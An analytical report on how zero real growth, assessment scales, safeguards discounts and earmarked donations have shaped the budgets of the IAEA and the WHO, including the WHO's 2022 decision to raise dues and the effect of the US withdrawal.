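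Amano asked for much less in 2013, but the talks went worse. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Budget* (2013) describes how the Board failed to agree in June and had to hold a special session in July. Some members wanted no increase at all, and members separately disagreed over technical cooperation. The United States, unusually, took a harder line than the rest of the Geneva Group. After automatic spending cuts took effect at home, its delegation refused even an increase for inflation until July. The Board reached agreement on 31 July.

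After that, directors general stopped asking for large increases. Grossi proposed zero real growth in his draft budgets for 2022–2023, 2024–2025 and 2026–2027, and in the IAEA's *The Agency’s Budget Update for 2025* he said that adhering to it was his established position. The gap between requested and approved budgets understates the policy's effect in recent years because the secretariat no longer includes its full needs in its regular budget requests.

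### The workload

The agency's work grew throughout this period, though at very different rates depending on the measure. The best recent figures are for safeguards. They come from Findlay (2025), in *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy “Boom”*, which compares 2012 with 2023:

| | 2012 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 692 | 724 | +5% |
| Inspections | 1,962 | 2,324 | +18% |
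| Visits to verify a facility's design | 604 | 676 | +12% |
| Complementary access visits | 57 | 136 | +139% |

Complementary access lets inspectors visit places beyond the usual inspection points. It is available in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency wider rights to information and access.

Inspections rose by about 1.6% a year, so the 5% in the earlier calculation is too high for this period. At 1.6%, zero real growth would leave about 84% of the initial resources per inspection after 11 years. But the workload had grown much faster before. Findlay cites a US National Nuclear Security Administration estimate that, over 25 years, the number of safeguarded facilities more than tripled (about 4.5% a year) and the amount of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium under safeguards rose sixfold (about 7.4% a year).

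The number of agreements in force is a poorer guide. By June 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states, and in 2023 it did so in 142 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. Many of the states that joined late have little or no nuclear material, so each adds some paperwork but few inspections. An Additional Protocol can even reduce routine inspections once the agency is satisfied that a state has no undeclared material. The secretariat expected large savings from this, but the agency's external auditor found that the secretariat could not demonstrate them "in hard figures".

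The safeguards budget grew by 12.5% between 2019 and 2023, while euro-area prices rose by 17.6%, so its purchasing power fell by about 4%. The agency has increasingly had to leave safeguards posts vacant, and it is not allowed to fill them using voluntary contributions or experts lent by governments.

Published figures for the number of inspectors differ widely. In 2016 Findlay put it at around 250 and noted that it had stayed at that level for several years. In 2026 Carlson and Tilemann put it at "some 800". The agency cannot have tripled its inspectorate in between, since its safeguards budget rose by only 27% over that decade before adjusting for inflation. The lower figure most likely counts the staff whose main job is to inspect facilities. With 250 inspectors, the 3,136 inspections and other visits in 2023 come to 12 or 13 per inspector. The higher figure is close to the size of the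 whole Safeguards Department, which also employs analysts, technicians and laboratory staff.

If the figure of 250 is right, the agency took on many more facilities without hiring many more inspectors. It relied more on cameras and other remote monitoring and added analysts at headquarters.

### If nuclear power expands

By the end of 2024, 31 governments had pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Grossi wrote in his foreword to the 2026–2027 budget that he expected the amount of material and number of facilities under safeguards to grow rapidly as a result. If the safeguards workload also tripled and the budget had zero real growth, the IAEA would have a third of today's resources for each unit of work.

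Findlay expects a much slower increase, at least at first. China had 30 reactors under construction in August 2024, more than any other country. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require China, as a nuclear-weapon state, to place them under safeguards, and it will not do so. Reactors under construction in states without nuclear weapons would add about 20 large facilities by the early 2030s, and India might add seven more. Together, these would raise the 2023 total by less than 4%. Other reactors will close, although inspectors have to monitor their fuel for years afterwards.

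The cost of safeguarding each new facility is harder to predict. Several countries are interested in small modular reactors, which factories would produce in series. In some designs the fuel flows through the reactor, so inspectors cannot account for it by counting fuel assemblies. Other reactors would operate in remote places or on barges. The agency expects to need model safeguards approaches for at least nine advanced reactor types, and it must do much of this work before the reactors start up. Its section for new safeguards concepts already has trouble filling regular posts and depends on experts lent by governments.

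Forecasts of this kind have been wrong before. A 2010 study sponsored by the US Department of Energy predicted that the Safeguards Department's duties would "quickly outstrip its resources" by 2030 unless its budget grew significantly. The study assumed that nuclear power would grow as people then expected, but the Fukushima accident the following year led several countries to close reactors or cancel plans. Findlay gives no cost estimate for 2050 and notes that the secretariat cannot produce one either. A budget policy that does not account for workload is poorly suited to this uncertainty, because members would have to negotiate an exception each time the work grew faster than expected.

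### What the agency put off

Managers under a tight annual budget can postpone repairs, new equipment and training without stopping any inspections that year. The damage shows only after many years. The clearest example is the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, which analyse inspection samples and do research for farming and medicine. Findlay reports that until a few years before 2016 they were in poor condition, lagged behind current technology and did not meet the agency's own recommendations on safety and security.

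The members eventually agreed to rebuild the laboratories. In 2009 the Board set up a fund for major investments, and in 2013 the agency opened a new laboratory for nuclear material on time and within budget. The laboratories for farming and medicine had to wait longer. Their renovation was to cost €31 million. The agency hoped to raise €20.6 million of that from donors by the end of June 2015, but by July it had €8.3 million.

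The agency also put off spending on equipment. It planned to replace 200 to 250 old surveillance cameras in 2016–2017 at a cost of €7 million, but the regular budget contained no money for this. It repeatedly deferred upgrades to its computer systems. It could not afford wide-area environmental sampling, which might reveal secret nuclear facilities.

Similar gaps remained in 2025. According to Findlay, the regular budget did not cover €10.3 million for safeguards instruments and related services, €5.7 million for information technology updates and €3.2 million for safeguards training. Donors usually pay for such items, but the agency cannot count on this money when it plans several years ahead.

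The UN Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews how UN organizations are run, examined the IAEA in 2012. According to Findlay, it concluded that zero real growth had "to some extent prevented the Agency from making appropriate investments in infrastructure" and modern technology. It also found that the agency spent about 0.6% of its annual budget on staff training, compared with around 1% at many other UN organizations.

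### Did the limit make the agency more efficient?

The same inspectors also saw benefits in zero real growth, which they described as a "stimulus towards striving for efficiency gains and continuous reform". They credited the agency with better planning, risk management and accounting. Member governments told them that the IAEA was among the better-performing UN organizations, and some attributed this to the limit on its budget.

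The IAEA's good reputation is weak evidence for that claim. Nearly every organization in the UN system was held to zero real growth, so the policy alone cannot explain why the IAEA did better than others. Shea gives stronger evidence by describing what the Safeguards Department changed. It gave inspectors computers, persuaded plant operators to submit their records digitally, and used regional offices so that inspectors could spend more of their time inspecting. It also rewrote some procedures to get the same assurance in other ways. Shea judged the agency's verification abilities in 2006 "vastly superior" to those of 1970.

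The department might have adopted computers anyway, but a tight budget gave it a reason to do so sooner. Some of its other savings came from cutting work, such as optional inspections in nuclear-weapon states. Those cuts may have been sensible, since such inspections do little to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

Canada used the limit to argue for a system that ties spending to results. It also supported Amano when he told each department to cut its budget by 5% and then compete for the money to start new projects. The budget totals show little sign that such pressure moved money from less useful to more useful work, as it should in principle. Safeguards have received between 37% and 40% of the regular budget since at least 2000, partly because members link increases for safeguards to increases for technical cooperation. Shea adds that the director general refused proposals to cut other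 programmes to pay for safeguards.

A 2012 report from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory called zero real growth unsustainable for the IAEA's regular budget, but advised against additional money until the agency had completed reforms already under way. The advice was reasonable in 2012, when the agency still had obvious savings to make.

More than a decade later, the savings are small compared with the cuts. For 2026–2027, the secretariat identified €4.4 million in efficiencies, about 0.5% of the two-year regular budget. Members cut €51.0 million from the draft, more than eleven times as much.

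## Who pays for what at the IAEA: assessment scales, discounts and linked budgets

The IAEA's members share the cost of a budget increase very unequally. If they added €10 million to the regular budget, the United States would owe about €2.5 million and China about €1.9 million, while each of the 21 smallest payers would owe €100. Governments that pay a large part of every increase have more reason to question it, so the scale of assessments affects who opposes growth. So do shielding, which is the discount that poorer members get on the cost of safeguards, and an informal link between money for safeguards and money for technical cooperation.

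### Why the United States pays 25%

The US base rate at the IAEA is three percentage points above the UN's maximum. According to Findlay, when Congress sought in 1999 to lower the American share to 22% throughout the UN system, it exempted the IAEA. A law for fiscal year 2003 accepted the 25% share and called for contributions "commensurate with the criticality of its mission". Other organizations got no such exemption. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) lists the United States at 22% and China at 20.006%.

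The extra three points are worth about €13.2 million a year. If the United States moved to 22%, the agency's assessed income would stay the same, but most other members would pay about 4% more. They would have to absorb that increase before they could consider any growth. A lower share might not make the United States pay more reliably. At the end of August 2026, it had paid the FAO nothing towards that year's dues and owed $90.3 million and €58.3 million from earlier years.

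China's share has changed much more. The Congressional Research Service put it at 11.6% of the IAEA's regular budget in 2021. China's UN share is now about 20%, which comes to about 19.2% after the IAEA's adjustment. At the 2026 budget, the increase costs China more than €33 million a year and saves the other members the same amount in total. The agency gets no extra money from the change, but China now has a much larger financial stake in whether the budget grows.

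### How shielding works

Safeguards costs rose sharply after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Developing countries complained that they were paying for inspections of a nuclear industry that was mostly in rich countries. In 1971 the members agreed to give the poorer ones a discount on their safeguards dues.

Under the income test Findlay describes, a member qualified if its national income per person was less than a third of the average for the ten richest members. Most members qualified. The richest members pay more than their base rate to make up the difference.

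In 2015 the discounted members saved a little over €6.1 million, about 4.6% of the safeguards budget. Ten of them, including Brazil, Turkey, India and Saudi Arabia, saved €4.3 million of this. China alone saved nearly €1.8 million. The United States paid about €2 million more than its base rate would have required.

By then the discount no longer matched need very well. Greece had lost its discount in 2012 because the agency had classified it by its income in 2006, before its economy collapsed, and the rules provided no way to restore it. Saudi Arabia, which was much richer, still had one. Congo and Papua New Guinea were poorer than most members with a discount but paid the full base rate, because they had joined after the phase-out began and the UN did not class them among the least developed countries.

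The phase-out of shielding began in 2006, the year Findlay gives for the decision, but the members had agreed to it three years earlier. The IAEA's *Record of the First Meeting* (2003) shows a committee of the General Conference endorsing it in September 2003 as part of a larger package. According to a US diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks (2009), the Board had already agreed to a phase-out in 2000 and then delayed it in the 2003 budget talks.

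The plan divided the discounted members into four categories, mainly by income per person relative to a reference average, and raised their payments in yearly steps:

| Category | Income per person, as a share of the average | Phase-out begins | Full rate reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 20% | 2006 | 2012 |
| 2 | 11% to 20% | 2008 | 2019 |
| 3 | Below 11% | 2008 | 2024 |
| 4 | Least developed countries | 2008 | 2032 |

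Group of 77 members that belonged in Category 1 got the slower timetable of Category 2. China was in Category 3 and has paid its full base rate since 2024.

The IAEA lists 122 of its 180 members as "shielded" for 2026, but only the least developed countries still get a discount. They pay 88% of their base rate for safeguards. Afghanistan, for example, saves about €1,000 a year.

### Whether a discount can cap a budget

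Shielding changes how members divide the safeguards budget, but not its size. Suppose the budget is 100 and the poorer members' base rates add up to 20%. With a 40% discount, they pay 12 and the richer members pay 88, so the agency still receives 100. If the members raise the budget to 110, the two groups pay 13.2 and 96.8.

The discount can therefore limit growth only by changing how governments negotiate. It makes an increase in safeguards spending cheaper for poorer members and more expensive for richer ones. By 2015 this effect was small. For every €10 million added to safeguards that year, the United States would have paid about €2.65 million, compared with €2.5 million without the discount. The extra €150,000 is unlikely to have decided American policy on the agency, given that in 2013 the United States paid €35.7 million for safeguards through its dues and gave another €22.2 million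 voluntarily.

The timing also suggests that shielding did not hold the budget down. Safeguards grew to almost half of the regular budget by the early 1980s, while the discount was in force. In 2003, members agreed on how to end the discount and at the same time approved the 10% budget rise for 2004–2007. This was the first significant increase in more than 15 years, according to the IAEA press release in the Acronym Institute's *Budget Breakthrough, Mounting Challenges* (2003). The discount had almost disappeared by the time members adopted a flat budget for 2026–2027.

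Shielding did take up negotiating time. The cable published by WikiLeaks reports that memories of the 2003 talks "still haunt diplomats" and that in 2009 governments opposed to budget growth refused even to discuss reopening the issue.

In 2014, 116 of the agency's 162 members had a discount, more than the two-thirds needed to pass a budget in the General Conference. They could have pressed for more safeguards at the rich members' expense, but they pressed for technical cooperation instead, so low cost was not enough to win their support for safeguards.

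### The link between safeguards and technical cooperation

The founders required all members to share the cost of safeguards but left technical cooperation projects to voluntary contributions. The regular budget pays for managing those projects, but not for the projects themselves. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty increased spending on safeguards, the work that all members had to fund grew, while the work developing countries valued most depended on donors. Those countries demanded that the regular budget pay for technical cooperation too, or that the technical cooperation fund grow whenever safeguards spending did.

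In 1981 they used their majority in the General Conference to pass a resolution calling for technical cooperation to be funded from the regular budget or from other "comparably" predictable and assured resources. The major donors ignored the part about the regular budget. Instead, the Board began to set targets for the voluntary fund several years ahead and calculate each member's share. For example, a 2004 IAEA resolution set a target of $77.5 million for 2005 and noted the same target for 2006, along with planning figures of at least $78.5 million for 2007 and 2008. For 2021 the target was €89.6 million, and the American share, at the 25% base rate, was €22.4 million.

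Many members do not pay their share. In 2014, by Findlay's figures, 79 members paid in full, 23 paid part and ten paid more than the agency asked. That leaves at least 50 that paid nothing, many of which receive projects. Recipients other than the least developed countries must also pay 5% of each project's cost, with at least half due before the agency signs contracts. Since 1997 the secretariat has considered members' payment records when allocating projects and buying equipment or expert services, though Findlay suspects it has been lenient.

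The fund has nevertheless been fairly reliable. It received between 89% and 96% of its target each year in the decade to 2014. In 2013 it received 92.7% of its target, while the agency collected 92.8% of its compulsory dues. Unpaid dues remain a debt that the agency may recover later, unlike a shortfall in the fund. But the similar figures weaken the argument that technical cooperation needs compulsory funding to be predictable.

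Developing countries also appeal to the agency's purpose. The Statute's first objective is to spread the benefits of atomic energy, and Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits countries that can help others with peaceful nuclear technology to do so. Egypt's delegate told an IAEA committee in 2003 that the vast majority of the treaty's parties were meeting their obligations, and that most of them would rather see scarce money help countries develop than pay for ever more expensive safeguards because of a few actual or alleged violators.

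The major donors reply that development aid is voluntary by international custom, and they do not want to set a precedent for other UN agencies. They also fear that developing countries would use a combined budget to block money for safeguards until technical cooperation got at least as much. Many doubt that the programme is well run. Findlay reports complaints about thin project applications and too little time to review them, and the agency's external auditor was highly critical in 2011.

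In another leaked cable, from 2010, a French diplomat calls technical cooperation "the price we pay for developing countries' acquiescence" in safeguards. Britain's ambassador reportedly said that London did not care much about the programme because it cost so little. Britain contributed about £2.7 million in 2014, or roughly 0.02% of its foreign aid. Findlay points out that if the sums are so small, it is hard to see why donors resist putting them in the regular budget. Fear of losing control over future increases explains their resistance better than the present cost does.

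Unlike shielding, this link can make it much more expensive to expand safeguards. In 2012, spending on technical cooperation was half of spending on safeguards. If developing countries insist on keeping that ratio, an extra €10 million for safeguards requires another €5 million for technical cooperation, and the United States pays €3.75 million of the increase instead of €2.5 million. A donor that wants more inspections may decide against them at that price.

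The link can also help members agree on growth. The 2003 package combined more money for safeguards with a target for the technical cooperation fund, a gradual end to shielding, and up to ten years instead of five for members to pay off arrears. The negotiators call it a "very delicately balanced compromise" in the IAEA document that presents the package. Japan accepted it but still wanted zero nominal growth in future. It also warned that it might stop paying its full share of the technical cooperation fund if other members kept falling short.

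In 2013 the two sides failed to reach such a compromise in time. According to Findlay, the secretariat believed Western governments had concentrated on the regular budget and neglected developing countries' concerns. At a special session in July, the Board set up a working group on the agency's finances, including ways to make the technical cooperation fund "sufficient, assured and predictable". The group held 15 plenary meetings over nine months, and in its report it mostly asked members to give more and pay on time. It persuaded them to set the fund's targets in euros instead of dollars, which made the targets easier to compare with the regular budget, but it did not resolve the main dispute.

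### Findlay's grand bargain

In 2016 Findlay proposed to settle these disputes together. The regular budget would pay for technical cooperation, nuclear security and all other core work. To reassure the major donors, the Board would fix the ratio of safeguards to technical cooperation, perhaps at 60:40, for a set number of years. Shielding would end at once, and the least developed countries would instead get a discount on the whole budget. The richer members would put their savings into an emergency fund.

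He thought both sides would gain, because developing countries would get assured money for technical cooperation and Western governments would get it for nuclear security, which they largely paid for through donations. The members had also recently begun negotiating the regular budget and the technical cooperation fund on the same timetable.

Ten years later, members have carried out little of this:

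| Proposal | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Technical cooperation in the regular budget | Projects still depend on voluntary contributions |
| Nuclear security in the regular budget | Still depends mostly on donations |
| Other core work in the regular budget | Total work waiting for donors has more than doubled since 2018 |
| Immediate end to shielding | Phase-out continued on its original timetable |

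Findlay also wanted members to ratify the amendment allowing a two-year budget, which was still on the General Conference's agenda in 2021 (IAEA 2021). Mayhew and Kirsten report that when the nuclear security fund was created in 2002, some members expected compulsory funding to follow eventually, but the idea has never won consensus. Carlson and Tilemann warn that relying on voluntary money can distort the balance of interests among members and weaken the agency's neutral international character.

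The size of the change may be one obstacle. Adding the draft technical cooperation target for 2027 (€98 million) and the €43.0 million that nuclear security needs from donors would raise the regular budget by about 32%. Much of that would replace money that donors already give, but they could no longer reduce or redirect it. Members that now ignore their technical cooperation targets would owe the money and could eventually lose their votes if they didn't pay. Some of the countries that want compulsory funding would therefore have to pay more themselves.

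The fixed ratio would protect donors from open-ended demands for technical cooperation, but it would also turn the informal link into a rule. At 60:40, every extra €10 million for safeguards would require about €6.7 million more for technical cooperation, and the United States would owe about €4.2 million of the combined €16.7 million.

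## The freeze on member dues at the WHO and its partial reversal

The WHO's members also adopted zero real growth in the 1980s, and in the 1990s they stopped adjusting for inflation. The organization kept growing because governments and foundations increased their voluntary contributions. By 2020–2021 dues covered only 16% of its programme budget. In 2022 the members agreed to raise dues in steps, and they have since approved two increases of 20%. But the United States, which owed more than a fifth of all dues, has left, so the total the WHO can bill its members is now only about 11% higher than before the first increase.

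### The two freezes

Accounts of the first freeze date it to either 1980 or the 1982–1983 budget, and both dates probably refer to the same decision. According to Global Health Watch's *Money Talks at the World Health Organization* (2017), a chapter in a report by health campaigners, the World Health Assembly voted in 1980 to hold dues constant in real terms, starting with the 1982–1983 budget. Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer (2023), in *Flexibly funding WHO*, say only that the freeze began in the early 1980s, and they date zero nominal growth to a second Assembly decision in 1993.

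The first freeze was part of a push by large donors, led by the United States, for zero real growth across the UN system. According to a United Nations record from December 1981, the American delegation wanted "zero net programme growth" in the UN's own budget and complained that savings went into new spending when they should have gone back to taxpayers.

The United States also quarreled with the WHO in particular. The WHO had drawn up a list of essential medicines, and American drug companies opposed this work. Many observers saw this as one reason the United States withheld dues in 1985. Halfdan Mahler, then director-general, called the practice "financial hostage". Global Health Watch reports that the United States paid only 20% of what it owed to UN agencies that year, but this may be a confused reference to the 20% limit in the Kassebaum amendment. The WHO was certainly short of money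 by 1989, when it collected only 70% of its dues and the United States owed the largest share of the rest.

There is less evidence about who pressed for the second freeze. Notes by the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, attribute it to American insistence and cite a 2009 work by Lee.

The 1993 decision did not freeze the budget immediately. According to the United Nations' *World Health Organization (WHO)*, the Assembly that year approved $822.1 million for 1994–1995, 35% more than the budget for 1988–1989. The budget for 1998–1999 was $842.7 million, 2.5% more than for 1994–1995.

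In January 1999 the new director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, asked the Executive Board to restore the adjustment for inflation and exchange rates. "Zero nominal growth has nothing to do with zero," she said in the WHO's *Director-General's introduction to the proposed budget 2000-2001* (1999). "It is all about minus." According to the WHO's *Proposed budget 2000-2001* (1999), the regular budget lost 21% of its purchasing power from 1988 to 1999 compared with zero real growth. Part of this loss came before 1993, when members' policy was to offset inflation and exchange rates but they allowed too little for them. The 1988–1989 budget alone was 4% too small. Over ten years the WHO cut the number of posts funded by the regular budget from 2,889 to 2,617, although that budget rose by 29% in dollars.

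To show that the organization could save money, Brundtland had moved about $20 million from general management to health programmes and countries. In May 1999 the Assembly's budget committee nevertheless recommended the same working budget as before, $842,654,000. In its draft resolution, included in the WHO's *Third report of Committee A* (1999), the committee noted that some members had difficulty paying more and asked Brundtland to find further savings of 2–3%. By then other governments besides the United States had a reason to keep dues flat. Brundtland herself had acknowledged that poorer members had little money to spare.

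Members later allowed small increases. They appropriated 4% more in total for 2004–2005 than for 2000–2001, according to the WHO's *Appropriation resolution for the financial period 2004-2005* (2003). In 2017 they raised dues by 3%, or $28 million, for 2018–2019, according to the WHO's *Seventieth World Health Assembly update, 24 May* (2017). Britain had supported an increase at the Executive Board's meeting that January, but only on the understanding that it set no precedent and that zero growth remained British policy for the whole UN system.

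### How the budget grew without dues

The share of the budget that came from dues fell in every decade. The first two rows below use Global Health Watch's figures, and the rest use budget totals from the WHO and from Iwunna and colleagues:

| Period | Dues | All funds or total budget | Share from dues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 (one year) | $75 million | $100 million | 75% |
| 1986–1987 | $543 million | $980 million | 55% |
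| 2000–2001 | $843 million | $1,939 million | 43% |
| 2018–2019 | $957 million | $4,422 million | 22% |
| 2020–2021 | $957 million | $5,840 million | 16% |

Iwunna and colleagues give a lower share for 2020–2021, 12%, because they compare dues with the $8.0 billion the WHO eventually received. Donors sent far more than planned during the COVID-19 pandemic, though none of the extra money went to the base budget.

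Voluntary money overtook dues around 1990. Global Health Watch dates the change to 1988–1989, while a 1996 study that drew on the audited accounts, summarized in Global Health Watch's *Financing the WHO*, dates it to 1990–1991. The study found that voluntary funds grew by more than 60% in real terms from 1984–1985 to 1992–1993. Ten governments in Europe, North America and Japan gave roughly 70% of the voluntary money that went to assisted activities. As at the IAEA, many governments that wanted lower dues were still willing to pay for work they chose themselves.

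The WHO's *Rationale for an increase in assessed contributions* (2022) states that the budget has grown by about 580% in real terms since 1948, when 61 governments provided most of a budget of roughly $15 million. These figures are hard to reconcile. American consumer prices rose about elevenfold between 1948 and 2021, so $15 million in 1948 was worth some $170 million in 2021. The 2020–2021 budget of $5.8 billion comes to $2.9 billion a year, which is 17 times as much and implies growth of about 1,600%. The paper may have used a later starting year or a different price index. By either figure, the WHO's total budget is now several times its early size in real terms.

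The WHO's working budget for 1984–1985, which members funded mainly through dues, was $520.1 million, according to the United Nations. Dues for 2022–2023 were $956.9 million, but American prices had risen to about 2.8 times their earlier level, so the later sum bought around 35% less. The freeze held down the money that members controlled together, and the WHO depended on individual donors for nearly all of its growth.

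### From deadlock to the decision of May 2022

The pandemic led members to reconsider their dues. In January 2021 the Executive Board set up a Working Group on Sustainable Financing of member states, chaired by Björn Kümmel of Germany's health ministry. Several groups reviewing the WHO's response to COVID-19 had called for higher dues. One independent panel wanted dues to cover two-thirds of the base budget, and two oversight committees wanted them to cover as much of it as possible, even all of it.

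The secretariat's main argument was about who sets priorities. Between 2017 and 2021 the Assembly and the Board passed 396 resolutions and decisions, with an estimated cost of $12.3 billion, without providing the money at the same time. The WHO also pointed out that its 2020–2021 budget was 99% funded overall but still had shortfalls in individual offices and programmes totalling $615 million. Donor conditions kept it from moving surplus money to cover them.

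After considering ways to define and cost the WHO's essential functions, the Working Group's leaders proposed that dues should cover at least half of the base budget. *WHO Member States Fail to Agree on Raising Assessed Contributions* (Fletcher, 2022) reports that about 90 of the 100 countries that sent written responses supported an increase, including the whole African bloc and most of the European Union. Diplomatic observers named the United States, Russia, Brazil, Japan, Monaco and Poland as holdouts, and China took no clear position. In January 2022 the group reported that it had not reached consensus "given the limited time".

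The proposal would eventually cost all members together only about $600 million more a year, and the United States would owe less than $140 million of that. But while American voluntary payments came from several agencies' budgets, an increase in dues would need the approval of Congress, where the Biden administration faced growing Republican opposition. Observers told Fletcher that some governments also feared an increase at the WHO would lead to higher dues throughout the UN system. Britain had guarded against the same risk in 2017.

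The Assembly could have adopted higher dues by a two-thirds vote, and the written responses suggest that supporters might have won one, but they kept negotiating. In March 2022 members asked the secretariat to explain why it needed the increase, why the target was 50%, how it would use the money and why members could not assign dues to particular parts of the budget. The secretariat answered in April, before the group's seventh meeting.

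On 24 May the Assembly adopted the group's recommendations in full. The WHO's announcement (2022) describes an agreement among members and mentions no vote, which fits the Assembly's usual practice of deciding by consensus. Dues were to rise first by 20% in 2024–2025, then reach half of the base budget by 2028–2029 if possible and by 2030–2031 at the latest.

Members tied the higher dues to improvements in transparency, efficiency, accountability and compliance, which a task group of member states would recommend. They also asked the WHO to study a replenishment mechanism, which could bring in money from more donors. The 2022 decision set a target and a timetable but did not oblige any government to pay more, because the Assembly still had to approve each increase as part of a new budget.

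The target is a percentage of the base budget for 2022–2023, although the WHO's announcement uses the looser term "core budget". Because that sum is fixed, members can reach the target only by raising dues. If the target were a percentage of each new budget, they could also reach it by cutting the budget.

### The two increases

In May 2023 the Assembly approved the first 20% increase, probably also by consensus, in resolution WHA76.1, the budget for 2024–2025. Brazil warned during the debate that adopting any increase in dues would be impossible without clear improvements in transparency and administration, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Member-states Greenlight $6.83b Budget for 2024-25; Countries Demand More Transparency*. Wording on earmarked money caused another dispute. Down To Earth's *Historic 20% increase in assessed contributions* reports a warning that a WHO resolution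 was about to mention earmarking for the first time, and that donors could later use the wording to push for less flexible funding.

The second increase met more resistance. *WHO Faces China Pushback on Member State Fee Increase* (Anderson, 2025) describes the Executive Board's debate in February 2025. China complained that it did not know how much it would have to pay and asked for alternatives, including an increase as low as 5%. Chile and Peru supported higher dues in principle but worried about the cost when their budgets were tight.

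China had more at stake than most members because a new UN scale of assessments raised its share at the same time, as Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* explains. The rise from about 15% to 20%, together with a 20% increase in total dues, would raise China's WHO dues by more than half, or about $50 million a year.

The Assembly's budget committee approved the increase on 20 May 2025. Anderson (2025), in *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*, calls this a vote but reports that the chamber was silent and nobody objected, so the committee in effect decided by consensus. China pledged $500 million over five years, but it was unclear whether this included its higher dues. If it did, the increase in dues would account for about half of the $100 million a year, and only the rest would be additional voluntary money.

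### The American withdrawal

By then the WHO was losing its largest donor. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice if the country paid its dues for the current fiscal year in full. In February 2025 the WHO reported that the United States had not yet paid all its dues for 2024–2025, and the country still owed money when it left.

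American dues for 2022–2023 were $219.3 million, according to Iwunna and colleagues, so the first 20% increase would have raised them to about $263 million for 2024–2025. The total loss was much larger, because the United States had been expected to provide $900 million in dues and voluntary contributions over those two years. More than two-thirds of that was voluntary, so the United States could have paid its dues in full and still left most of the gap.

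The WHO froze hiring, moved meetings online and limited technical support to the most critical missions. Chakamba reports that it was $600 million short for 2025 and expected a gap of $1.8 billion for 2026–2027. It began to cut staff. In February the secretariat lowered its proposed base budget for 2026–2027 to $4.9 billion. In May members approved $4.2 billion, about 15% less than the previous budget.

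Headquarters lost nearly a quarter of its budget and the regional offices 14%, with the largest cut in dollars, $153 million, in Africa. In some places, the cuts were larger than the fall in activity. The WHO's budget director, Imre Hollo, told members that even the reduced budgets were larger than what offices outside headquarters and the European region were expected to spend. But the WHO still had to find about $1.65 billion for the new budget, and officials planned to scale work up or down depending on how much money arrived.

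The second increase in dues covered only a small part of the loss. Chakamba reports that it would add roughly $180 million over two years, a fifth of what the United States had been expected to provide in 2024–2025. A 20% increase on all members' dues would have added about $230 million. The $180 million figure makes sense if it excludes US dues.

### Higher dues or a smaller budget?

Dues now cover a larger share of the base budget, partly because the base budget is smaller. It was $4,968.4 million for 2022–2023, and the plan for 2024–2025 kept it at that level, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional organization for the Americas. Applying the two increases to the $956.9 million in dues that members owed before them gives these shares:

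| Budget | Dues | Base budget | Share from dues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | $957 million | $4,968 million | 19.3% |
| 2024–2025 | $1,148 million | $4,968 million | 23.1% |
| 2026–2027, counting American dues | $1,378 million | $4,200 million | 32.8% |
| 2026–2027, without American dues | $1,062 million | $4,200 million | 25.3% |

With American dues included, dues rise as a share of the base budget by 13.5 percentage points between 2022–2023 and 2026–2027. The share would have reached 27.7% if the base budget had stayed at $4,968 million, so higher dues account for about 8.5 points of the rise and the smaller budget for the other 5. In the second step alone, the smaller budget contributed slightly more than the higher dues.

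Without American dues, the share rises by only 6 points, and nearly two-thirds of that rise comes from the smaller budget. Apart from changes in the scale, each remaining member owes 44% more than before the two increases, but their combined dues are only 11% higher than what all members, including the United States, owed in 2022–2023. Inflation since then has probably offset most or all of that gain.

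Anderson reports that dues will make up 40% of the base budget in 2026–2027. That would require almost $1.7 billion in dues, well above what two 20% increases would raise even if the United States paid in full.

### The next increase

The Assembly has approved each recent two-year budget in the May before it starts, so the decision on dues for 2028–2029 should come in May 2027. As of December 2026, members have made no binding commitment to a third increase.

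Dues are already behind the 2022 timetable. The promised $600 million a year would bring them to about $2,160 million per two-year budget. With further increases of 20% per budget, dues would rise from $1,378 million to $1,984 million in 2030–2031, still short of that target, and pass it in 2032–2033 at $2,381 million. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, also told the Board in February 2025 that dues would reach the target in 2032–2033, and warned that the date would slip to 2034–2035 if members rejected the second increase.

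They approved it, but his estimate still counted American dues. The other members owe $1,062 million, and 20% increases from that base would not bring dues to $2.16 billion until 2034–2035. To meet the original deadline of 2030–2031, members would have to raise dues by more than 40% in each of the next two budgets.

The $2.16 billion estimate may be too low. It implies a base budget of about $4.3 billion for 2022–2023, but PAHO puts that budget at almost $5 billion, half of which is $2.48 billion. The lower estimate probably dates from before members enlarged the budget for that period. But if members now measured the target against the current budget, they would need $2.1 billion, or no increase at all if they cut the base budget in half again.

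China's position will matter more in 2027 than before because, with the United States gone, it owes more in dues than any other member. In 2025 it had already asked for a smaller increase. Germany remains the most prominent supporter of higher dues, and its representative told the Assembly in 2025 that the increase was "the best vaccination" against dependence on a few donors. The WHO's dues now also depend heavily on one government, China, although it owes a smaller share of the budget than the United States used to provide in dues and donations together.

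## Earmarked donor money

The WHO and the IAEA could take earmarked money without amending their charters because their founders had allowed them to accept gifts. At the WHO, gifts have grown larger than the dues they once supplemented, and donors decide what most of the gift money pays for.

### What happens to an earmarked grant

Suppose a government offers the WHO $10 million to introduce malaria vaccines in three countries. The WHO's financial regulations delegate to the director-general the power to accept gifts, so the donor and the secretariat settle the purpose, deadline and reporting between them, and no other member votes on the grant. According to the WHO's *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2024* (2025), the secretariat normally records the income once both sides sign a binding agreement. If the agreement gives only an indicative amount, the secretariat records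 the income when the cash arrives. Iwunna and colleagues report that the WHO signed 1,300 separate agreements in 2021.

The Assembly sets a budget for each programme, but it can't redirect the $10 million grant for malaria vaccines. If members later decide that cholera is more urgent, they can shift only dues and other flexible money.

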